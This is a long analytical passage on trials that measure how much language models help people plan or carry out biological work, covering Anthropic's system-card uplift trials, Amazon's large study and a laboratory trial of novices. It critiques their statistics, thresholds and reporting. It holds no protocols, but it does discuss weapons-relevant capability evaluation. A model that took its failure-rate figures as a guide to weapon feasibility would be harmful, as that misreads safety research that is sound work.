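AI developers also run uplift trials on their own models, usually shortly before release. Anthropic has reported several in its system cards, which describe how it tested each new model. Participants wrote plans and protocols but did no laboratory work. They generally used "helpful-only" versions of Claude, with the safeguards removed, so the results help indicate the most uplift that refusals could prevent.

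### Claude Opus 4 and the precautionary safeguards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial from the spring of 2025 in which novices drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude but no hints on how to use it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

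The control group scored 25% on average, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic divides the model group's score by the control group's and calls the result uplift, which gives 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Every participant made critical errors, with or without a model.

In its threat analysis, Anthropic had treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as acceptable and an uplift of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to be reassuring.

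That was sensible, because a trial this small can't distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. Anthropic reports a margin of ±13 points for both the control score and the Opus 4 score. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.7 to 3.7 if those margins are standard deviations, or about 1.4 to 4.4 if they are 95% confidence intervals for the averages.

The trial could have cleared Opus 4 or left the question open, but it could not have shown that the model was over the upper line, a ratio of 5. Scores can't exceed 100%, so with the control group at 25%, the highest possible ratio was 4. Anthropic's alternative trigger, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means the difference between the groups' scores, which could be at most 0.75.

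The rest of the evidence was mixed. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models for three days and found that the models substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 did two long virology tasks alone, scoring 83% on one and 72% on the other. Anthropic counted a score above 80% as a sign of dangerous capability.

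Anthropic's policy at the time required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain mass-casualty weapons and use them. It released Opus 4 under those protections and Sonnet 4 without them. Anthropic called the protections a "precautionary, provisional action" and wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It could no longer rule out the risk, which under its approach was reason enough to apply them.

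So the 2025 safeguards are not proof that Anthropic had found its model dangerous. Anthropic's policy puts the burden of proof on showing that ordinary safeguards are enough. A developer that waited for a finding of danger could have released the model with ordinary safeguards after the same trial.

### Protocols written by biologists

The next trial had more expert participants and a harder task. For Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), PhD-level biologists wrote a step-by-step laboratory protocol for a demanding virology procedure. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which includes 18 possible critical failures that would each probably make the protocol unworkable. Anthropic decided in advance that it would be an important warning sign if people using the model scored more than twice as high as the control group or averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

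The Opus 4.5 group scored 1.97 times as high as the internet-only group and averaged 5.8 critical failures, so it fell just short of the first warning sign. The table below compares this with the earlier trials. For the protocol trials, Anthropic reports the score with the model and the ratio, and dividing the score by the ratio gives the control score.

| Task and model | Internet only | With Claude | Gain in points | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
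|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon plan, Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 17 | 1.70 | 4.0 |
| Weapon plan, Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 38 | 2.53 | 4.0 |
| Protocol, Sonnet 3.7 | 31% | 40% | 10 | 1.32 | 3.3 |
| Protocol, Opus 4 | 27% | 50% | 22 | 1.82 | 3.7 |
| Protocol, Opus 4.5 | 34% | 67% | 33 | 1.97 | 2.9 |

If the control group in the Opus 4.5 trial had scored 33.4% instead of 33.9%, the ratio would have reached 2. Half a percentage point is negligible in a group of 11 people. The ratio also makes progress between models look smaller than it was. Opus 4 added 22 points and Opus 4.5 added 33, but the Opus 4.5 control group scored higher than the Opus 4 control group, probably because Anthropic gave everyone in the later trial four days instead of two. A higher control score lowers the ratio even when the model adds just as many points.

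Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 was not dangerous enough to need its next level of protections, which was meant for models that could help state weapons programmes, but admitted that the case was less clear than it would have liked. It also doubted that writing a good protocol predicts success in carrying one out.

Five months later, Anthropic repeated the protocol trial for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. The participants, PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours over three days. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had the model do the task alone five times.

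People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the control group and averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best ones still had two critical failures. People with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures by the new card's count, fewer than those with Opus 4.6, which may reflect their extra day or chance variation in groups of ten.

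Working alone, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical failures, and all five of its protocols scored at or above the midpoint of those written by people using it. The PhD biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do without them. Zhang and colleagues found the same with novices on most of their benchmarks, but the result is more surprising with PhDs.

Between the two cards, Anthropic also changed its threshold for a notable result from an average below 4.5 critical failures in November to one below 1.8 in April. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have met the old threshold. In November Anthropic had called that threshold highly conservative and said it might revise it, and in April it justified the new one by noting that the procedure was already known and published. The change had little practical effect, because Anthropic was going to apply its biology safeguards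 to Mythos Preview anyway. Still, a preregistered threshold is much less useful if the developer can change it when models get close.

### CB-1 and CB-2

By April 2026 Anthropic had rewritten its policy and was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons, and to use them, with potentially catastrophic results.
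- CB-2 is about novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

CB-1 is close to the threshold that Anthropic could not rule out for Opus 4. Anthropic still finds it hard to say confidently whether a given model meets CB-1. It treats its strongest models as if they do, and uses safety classifiers to screen their conversations.

For CB-2 an internet-only control is less informative, since the people of concern already have experts, so Anthropic has relied on other kinds of test. For Mythos Preview, ten PhD biologists, all with access to the model, had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic scenario. Outside experts graded the plans and judged how much the model had helped. They found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The median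 was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4, the score for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.

Nobody in either exercise worked without the model, so there is no comparison to check these judgements against.

The main biology exercises in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also had no internet-only group. (Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general release.) Five teams, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a catastrophic scenario. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. A parallel chemistry trial did have an internet-only group of three people, and the seven chemists with the model did considerably better.

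The trial that worried Anthropic most was a tabletop exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Six PhD biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease and three generalists, each worked for 16 hours with a partner who was expert in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

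Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. If specialists and generalists were equally good, generalists would still take the top two of six places about one time in five. The exercise also had no teams working without the model, so it can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.1 with five teams, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists'.

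Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not meet the CB-2 threshold because it rarely produced new ideas and tended to go along with a user's flawed plan. But the threshold had changed since April. The April wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic conceded then that, read literally, this already applied to many models, because they make people generally more productive. Under the June wording, a model meets CB-2 only if it can substitute for the scarce specialists whose absence is the main barrier to making novel weapons. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the company's policy changes.

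The new wording fits what Anthropic said in April it had always meant, a step change like having a world-leading expert always on call. But it leaves a gap. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, and that it would probably make expert teams faster and more likely to succeed at developing novel weapons. That appears to meet the April definition. A capable team that becomes faster and more likely to succeed is a serious danger even if the model hasn't replaced anyone on it.

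Although Anthropic judged that CB-2 had not been reached, it added filters to Fable 5 that restrict advanced biology research and gave vetted users access to Mythos 5. It kept the expanded safeguards for the next version, which it again judged to fall short of CB-2.

In Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, the biology experts' median rating was again 2 out of 4, and those who had tested both models rated the new one no higher than Mythos 5. Anthropic gave two more reasons for its verdict: the model sometimes misreported what published papers had found, and it misjudged how much detail a protocol needed. Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses were more pronounced in the helpful-only version that the experts used, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. This is a problem for a verdict based on the model's weaknesses, because the helpful-only version, which has no safeguards,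 is supposed to show the worst case. In November 2026 Anthropic kept the split between a safeguarded Fable and a restricted Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Amazon's larger trial

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon published a much bigger study in July 2026, with 527 participants, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some participants worked only without the model, some only with it, and a crossover group did both. Researchers can compare people in the crossover group with themselves, as in the novice study by Zhang and colleagues, and the group that never got the model shows how much people improve through practice alone. Blinded experts rated the plans.

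Amazon counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both when people drafted their plans and when they revised them. The model's uplift in biology did not meet this standard.

Requiring a minimum gain is a good idea, because a very large trial can find a statistically significant gain that is too small to matter. But a rule with this many conditions will often miss real effects. If the model's true benefit is exactly 10% of the scale, the measured gain will fall short of 10% about half the time, however many people take part. If the drafting and revising results were independent, both would reach 10% only about a quarter of the time. They are probably correlated, which would put the figure between a quarter and a half. A finding of "no material uplift" under this rule therefore does not rule out a gain of 10%.

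If Amazon split its participants evenly, each domain had about 130 people and each of the three groups about 44. By the formula used earlier for OpenAI's trial, comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is moderately large. This is an improvement on the roughly 0.8 in OpenAI's 2024 trial, and the crossover group should help detect smaller differences.

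Amazon's raters also judged 19% of the model-assisted plans they rated to be expert-level in instruction. This does not contradict the main finding, because people without the model may have done just as well. But if a model made a few decent plans excellent and left the rest unchanged, the average would barely move, even though those few plans would be the ones to worry about.

Amazon and Anthropic put the burden of proof in opposite places. Amazon's rule requires convincing evidence of uplift before it counts, while Anthropic acted on Opus 4 because it lacked convincing evidence of safety. On size alone, though, Amazon's rule is the stricter of the two. Four of the five gains in the table above exceed 10 points out of 100, including the 17 points from Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released without the stricter protections. (The scales differ, so this is only a rough comparison.)

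### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2025, OpenAI took a precaution much like Anthropic's, applying its safeguards for high biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on the web. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The following month Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google sets these levels below its danger thresholds to leave time to respond.

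All three companies have therefore tightened safeguards without claiming to have shown that their models would let a novice build a weapon.

### Criticism from outside

Ho and Berg argue that a low benchmark score is better evidence about risk than a high one. The same is true of planning trials, which also leave out the physical work. Anthropic largely agrees, calling text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios. It says it is unsure how important hands-on skill is and has funded longer studies on that question.

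This is a good but partial reply, and it explains why Anthropic treats a high score as a reason for more safeguards rather than as proof of danger. But it means that the trials become less useful as models improve. Once a model is so capable that no one can rule out the risk, another high score on a planning trial adds little evidence, and the decision depends on expert judgement.

McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a standard for what developers should publish about their chemical and biological tests. Outsiders should be able to see how a developer built and graded a test, how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, how people performed for comparison, and how the result affected the developer's decisions.

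By that standard, Anthropic's reporting is uneven. For Opus 4, it published the control group's score, the grader, the time limit and both thresholds. It left the number of participants out of its written account of the Opus 4.5 trial, then published it five months later in the Mythos Preview card. For Mythos 5, it described in words how much uplift the five testing teams reported but gave no scores.

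Anthropic defends withholding details by saying that some thresholds and results are too sensitive to publish, and that it shares its complete assessment with outside testers. That is a fair reason to keep a rubric for weapon plans private, but publishing the number of participants, or how widely their scores varied, seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

### Why a better plan is not a proportional rise in attacks

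Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 compares scores on written plans, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the model makes a biological attack two and a half times as likely. The figure is easy to misread that way because the thresholds of 2.8 and 5 came from an analysis of how much extra risk would be acceptable. Anthropic applied similar thresholds to the plan scores, which it considered the conservative choice.

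The ratio depends partly on how the rubric allocates points. Suppose 10 of the 100 points in the Opus 4 trial were for easy steps that everybody got right. Without those steps, the control group would have 15 points out of 90 and the Opus 4 group 53 out of 90. The ratio would be 3.5 instead of 2.5, well over the 2.8 threshold, even though the participants had written the same plans.

Partial credit is a bigger difficulty, because a plan can earn most of its points and still be certain to fail, as everyone's did in these trials. The critical failures in the protocol trials show that scores are only loosely connected to success. For simplicity, we can assume that each protocol passes each of the 18 checks independently and with the same probability.

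| Average critical failures | Chance of passing each check | Chance of passing all 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 (Opus 4.5) | 69% | about 1 in 820 |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 76% | about 1 in 140 |
| 1.8 (Anthropic's April 2026 line) | 90% | about 1 in 7 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the average number of critical failures fell by about a quarter, but the chance of a flawless protocol rose sixfold, assuming errors are independent. Real errors are not, so the exact figures mean little, though the pattern should hold whenever success requires getting many things right at once. A threshold set for risk may therefore not be conservative when applied to scores, because a modest improvement in score can accompany a large improvement in the chance of getting everything right, especially once a model has few errors left.

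Protocol scores can also overstate uplift. Anthropic points out that a large gap would remain between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts. If almost everyone fails in the lab, six times as many flawless protocols might produce hardly any more working results.

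## Do models help novices succeed in a laboratory?

In the largest public trial of novices working in a laboratory, only 9 of the 153 participants completed the main sequence of tasks. Five of them had only the internet, and four had language models as well. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues, including a researcher from METR, published the results in February 2026.

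The result surprised many experts, who had forecast that models would help a lot. Nine successes are too few to prove that chatbots are useless in the laboratory, and most of the other data point slightly toward a benefit.

### How the trial worked

Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Many probably knew the vocabulary but had never done the work, unlike the participants with backgrounds in English or film in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

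The participants attempted five harmless tasks. The first was a warm-up in handling very small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. The last task was to measure the amount of a particular RNA. Building a virus from its genetic sequence requires all three core skills, so the main result was the share of participants who succeeded at all three core tasks.

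Participants got an objective for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocol or instruction in using the equipment. They chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked but could not message anyone, post questions on forums or study the subject at home. Both groups could use search engines and YouTube. The group with models could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out during the last weeks of the trial.

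The grading was more objective than in the planning trials, where experts scored written plans against a rubric. Here instruments did most of the measuring, and each sample passed or failed on a fixed criterion. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had made them. Participants worked under pseudonyms, and two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected and mixed the two groups' samples.

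After the trial ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the passing mark for virus production because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. They also switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they knew which results belonged to which group, so they could not have chosen either change to favour one group.

### The results

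Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming a success rate for each core task. The table compares those assumed rates with the actual ones.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 78% | 82% | | |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 53% | 58% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 58.5% | 85.5% |
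| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 42% | 63% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | | |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 18.8% | 40.4% |

The people with models did better on four of the five tasks and worse on cloning. Hong and colleagues' assumptions were close for cell culture without models but far too optimistic about the other two core tasks. They had also assumed that models would help most with cloning (27 points) and least with cell culture (5 points). In the trial, cell culture showed the largest gain and cloning showed none.

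More than half the participants who had only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which is supposed to be hard to learn without a mentor because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

### What the main comparison could detect

The main comparison is fragile because few people finished all three core tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had finished all three. In the group with models, 12 people succeeded at cloning and 14 at virus production, but only 4 did both. In the internet-only group, 14 succeeded at cloning, 9 at virus production and 5 at both. If two more of the model users who produced the virus had also succeeded at cloning, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

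The trial's power can be estimated with a formula like the one used earlier for OpenAI's trial, adapted for success rates:

- Detectable difference = (1.64 + 0.84) × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with models, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The formula uses 1.64 instead of 1.96 because Hong and colleagues ran a one-sided test. With p₁ at 6.6% and p₂ at 20%, it gives a detectable difference of about 13 points, which matches the gap between them. So the trial had at least an 80% chance of finding an effect only if models raised the success rate to about 20% or more, three times the baseline.

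Hong and colleagues' own calculation gave a similar answer. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A trial with this baseline would need about 250 people per group to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate.

The main result therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but a doubling is still quite possible. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, supports much the same conclusion.

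### Cell culture

The cell culture result is the best single piece of evidence that models helped. Of the 77 people with models, 53 succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without, a risk ratio of 1.25 that just missed significance at the usual 5% threshold (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was significant (P = 0.025).

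There are three reasons to be careful with this. The tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would give P-values about twice as large. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. They argue that a correction would be too strict because each task measures a distinct skill, but if models made no difference to any of the four, the chance of at least one significant result would still be nearly 20%. Finally, counting only people who kept attending can bias a comparison if people drop out of the two groups for different reasons, though this is probably a small problem here because 13 people dropped out of one group and 12 out of the other.

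People with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and in fewer attempts. The average counts people who never succeeded as having taken the whole study, so part of the six-day difference comes from the higher success rate, and the typical successful person did not necessarily save six days.

A gain in cell culture is hard to address with refusals because cell culture is one of the most ordinary procedures in biology, and students and researchers ask about it all the time. If a model refused to help beginners with it, almost all the questions it refused would be legitimate.

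### Ahead on 21 of 22 steps

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show a lot of partial progress. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the steps, all but the final step of cloning.

Like the five tasks in OpenAI's trial, these steps were not independent, because the same people attempted all of them. Anyone who reached the end of a task had also passed its earlier steps. If each step were a separate coin toss, the chance of 21 or more heads would be about five in a million, but that calculation overstates the strength of the evidence.

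Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model for each task rather than relying on the coin-toss argument. It treats the steps of the task as an ordered sequence and estimates whether people with language models got further. The probability that they did ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is decent but not conclusive evidence of a benefit.

Much of the benefit came early. People with models were more likely to start the tasks at all, probably because a chatbot can quickly tell a beginner what a procedure is called and what it usually involves. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to succeed eventually. This is plausible for someone with more than eight weeks, but the cloning task gives reason for doubt. Model users were ahead at every step of that task except the last, where a slightly smaller share of them succeeded.

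### The pooled estimate

The main comparison is based on nine successes, so Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one analysis. That analysis included 765 pass-or-fail results, 279 of them passes.

The analysis estimates each person's general ability, because adding up the passes would count one talented person who passed five tasks as five separate pieces of evidence. It also estimates a separate effect for each task, then pulls that estimate towards the average of the others, more strongly when the task has little data. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

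For the sequence of three core tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. (If the assumptions of the analysis are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in this range.) For a hypothetical "typical" task of the same general kind, they estimated a ratio of 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that models help at about 78% for the core sequence and 86% for the typical task.

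These figures deserve less weight than the preregistered comparison because the analysis was post hoc. Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing the results, because so few people had finished. Researchers who choose an analysis this late can unintentionally pick the one that gives the most interesting answer. Hong and colleagues guarded against this by fitting four versions and choosing the one that best predicted results they had held back. The other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

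Partial pooling also assumes that the models' effects on the five tasks are related. If models gave unusually bad advice on cloning, the analysis would pull the estimate for cloning up towards the estimates for tasks where they gave good advice.

The pooled analysis is most useful for showing that models did not make novices much less successful. The lower end of the interval for the core tasks rose from 0.24 to 0.69, while the upper end fell only from 2.62 to 2.35. The upper end matters most for safety, and a ratio of 2.35 would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 15%.

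### What people did with the models

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but this varied widely, and some people hardly used the models. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph might be the quickest way to find out what is wrong with an experiment.

Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because people divided their use among several of them. But the result fits laboratory work, since a video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models were helping.

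Heavier users did not clearly do better. For cell culture, the odds ratio for success with heavier use was 1.39, but the confidence interval, from 0.71 to 2.73, is too wide to settle whether more use helps.

METR suggests that trials like this one may understate what models can do in real use. Such trials measure a model's abilities combined with the participants' skill in using it, and many people may be slow to learn how. Outside developers may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Hong and colleagues likewise say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

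### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

The usual explanation for the trial's result is that the models gave good enough instructions but the novices lacked the tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, to carry them out. If so, better models would not help much.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, tested this explanation against the trial's records. They looked closely at cloning, the one task on which the model group had done worse. Before starting bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. A language model ought to be good at this step because it requires only reasoning.

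In the original data, 60 of the 77 people with models requested materials for the task, and 56 of those requests included the right ones. Only 12 people went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested incorrect pieces, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people had used in their last attempt.

| Cloning task, people with models | Number |
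|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

So 29 people, not 56, reached the hands-on stage with choices that could have worked. Their success rate was 41%, about double the 21% that the original figures implied.

The table also breaks down the 65 failures. Seventeen people never requested any materials, 31 went to the bench with the wrong materials or the wrong method, and 17 made the right choices and still failed. On this count, only about a quarter of the failures were certainly due to poor manual skill.

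Choosing wrongly may have lowered the group's success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway, so they say the hands-on success rate "could be as high as" 41%. The people who chose correctly were probably also more careful or more able, so 41% is likely too high for the whole group. If the 31 who chose wrongly had chosen correctly and then done equally well, about 25 of the 77 would have succeeded, or 32%. If they had done half as well, the figure would be about 24%. Both rates are higher than the internet-only group's 18%.

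The transcripts show that the models often got this step wrong, and Hong and colleagues had already found that they frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Some people who chose wrongly, though, may have ignored good advice or asked a question too vague for any model to answer. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

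According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and they handle badly written prompts much better. They conclude that a future trial could find more uplift. That seems right for cloning but is less clear for the whole sequence, because only 14 of the 77 people with models succeeded at virus production. Even if all 14 had also succeeded at cloning, the overall success rate would have been 18%, against 6.6% with the internet alone. This trial would have had less than an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a risk ratio of nearly 3. However, better advice might also have helped with virus production.

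The reanalysis weakens the case for relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier, but it does not show that the barrier is gone, since more than half of those who chose correctly still failed. SecureBio researchers had already challenged that case on different grounds. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

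### Smaller laboratory studies

The Los Alamos study that began in 2024 was much smaller. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten of the laboratory's employees with no experience of this kind of work to attempt a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. They randomly assigned five to use the internet and five to use the internet plus OpenAI's o1 model.

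Three of the five people with the model finished on the first attempt, against one of the five without. With only four successes among ten people, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, Romero-Severson and colleagues report totals of four and three, although the individual results they describe add up to only two for the control group. Experts also stepped in when people got stuck, so the first attempts are the better evidence, though they are imperfect too. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and say it had too few people for statistical significance.

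The study's observations of how people used the models are more useful than its totals. In early versions, volunteers used a model that could handle video and speech, but most found these features distracting and went back to text. That model's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

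Romero-Severson and colleagues also argue that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance and describe in detail how people succeed or fail. Detailed records are valuable, and the notebooks from the Active Site trial changed the explanation for its main result. But without the control group and the numbers, nobody would have known there was a surprising result to explain.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also run internal laboratory studies but has published little about them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that novices in these studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates or comparison group for these results, so the novices might have succeeded without the model. The link with heavier use is also hard to interpret, because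 determined people will probably both ask more questions and work harder at the bench.

AISI reports that non-experts who used models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Even allowing for the difference between an odds ratio and a risk ratio, this suggests a much bigger effect on writing than Hong and colleagues found on laboratory work. The two results came a few months apart and involved models of roughly the same generation.

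### How far the result carries over to an attacker

In some ways the Active Site trial was easier than acting alone. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one project, and Hong and colleagues simplified some of the tasks, particularly cloning. In other ways it was harder. Participants could not read about the work in the evenings or ask a friend, and they had 156 hours spread over eight weeks, while someone with a serious purpose could take a year.

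These differences affect both groups, so they matter more for interpreting the absolute success rates than the uplift. They could change the uplift too. Extra time might let the internet-only group catch up, or let people with models turn their early lead into finished work. METR thinks the trial lowers the risk estimate for mid-2025 models and gives researchers a baseline for novices, which they had disagreed about before, but should not be the only basis for judging risk.

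The trial also gives a rough upper limit on how many successes refusals could have prevented, because the models ran without safety classifiers. Using the upper end of the pooled interval, people like these might have gained up to about 9 extra successes per 100 from mid-2025 models, which is the most that refusals could have prevented. The most likely number is much lower, around 2 per 100. The limit is probably higher for 2026 models, but this trial can't be used to calculate it.

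## Do trained biologists gain more than novices?

The laboratory trials by Active Site and Los Alamos recruited only beginners, which makes sense if the main danger of language models is that they let untrained people do what only specialists could do before. But people with some training may become dangerous first, because they need less help and know what to ask for. In that case, novice trials could keep finding no uplift while the risk from trained people rose.

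### Numbers against skill

Novices far outnumber biologists. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, according to a government figure that Jia and colleagues cite. At that rate, 25 years of graduates come to about 3.3 million people, or 1% of the US population. If biology graduates were no more likely than anyone else to want to kill large numbers of people, 99 out of 100 Americans with that wish would have no biology degree.

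*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy percent believed that AI already meaningfully raises the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They saw the lower barrier to entry for less skilled people and states as the chief threat.

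Whether novices' greater numbers outweigh trained people's greater skill depends largely on how many hard steps the work involves. Suppose a novice has a 30% chance of getting through each hard step, a trained person has an 80% chance, and a model adds 10 percentage points to both. The table shows how many extra successes the model would cause if 10,000 novices and 100 trained people each made one attempt.

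| Hard steps (invented numbers) | Extra successes, 10,000 novices | Extra successes, 100 trained people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 370 | 22 |
| 10 | 1 | 24 |

Novices account for nearly all the extra successes when there are three hard steps, but almost none when there are ten, because people who fail most steps rarely get through ten in a row.

The example also assumes that trained people are no more likely to attack than anyone else. Two famous cases suggest otherwise. Olvera describes in *Tacit Knowledge* how Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese doomsday cult, had doctors, engineers and microbiologists working on its weapons. The FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

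### What the trials show about skill

OpenAI's 2024 trial came closest to comparing the two groups, since biologists and students did the same tasks. The biologists gained more, but this could be because their version of GPT-4 was built not to refuse, or because of luck. If the scores varied as widely as the earlier estimate allows, chance alone would produce at least as large a difference between the groups' gains about 40% of the time.

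Zhang and colleagues found that novices gained a great deal from using models on computer-based tasks. Their experts worked without models, so we can't tell from the study who gains more, and the answer would depend on the measure anyway. On the virology test, novices went from about 5% to 28%, and an expert who copied o3's answers would go from 22% to 44%. Those gains are almost equal, at 23 and 22 points, but the novices' score rose more than fivefold, while the expert's would double. The expert would still have the higher score, which matters more if high scores are the danger.

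The user's own knowledge may be starting to matter less for writing protocols. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the model alone wrote protocols about as good as those that PhD biologists wrote with its help. If a model can do nearly all the planning, a novice who copies its plan will have roughly the plan a PhD biologist would have, and the remaining difference between them will be their skill in the lab.

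Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. They expect specialists to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, and experts from neighbouring fields to fill gaps in their knowledge. These differences are plausible, but no trial has measured them. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise.

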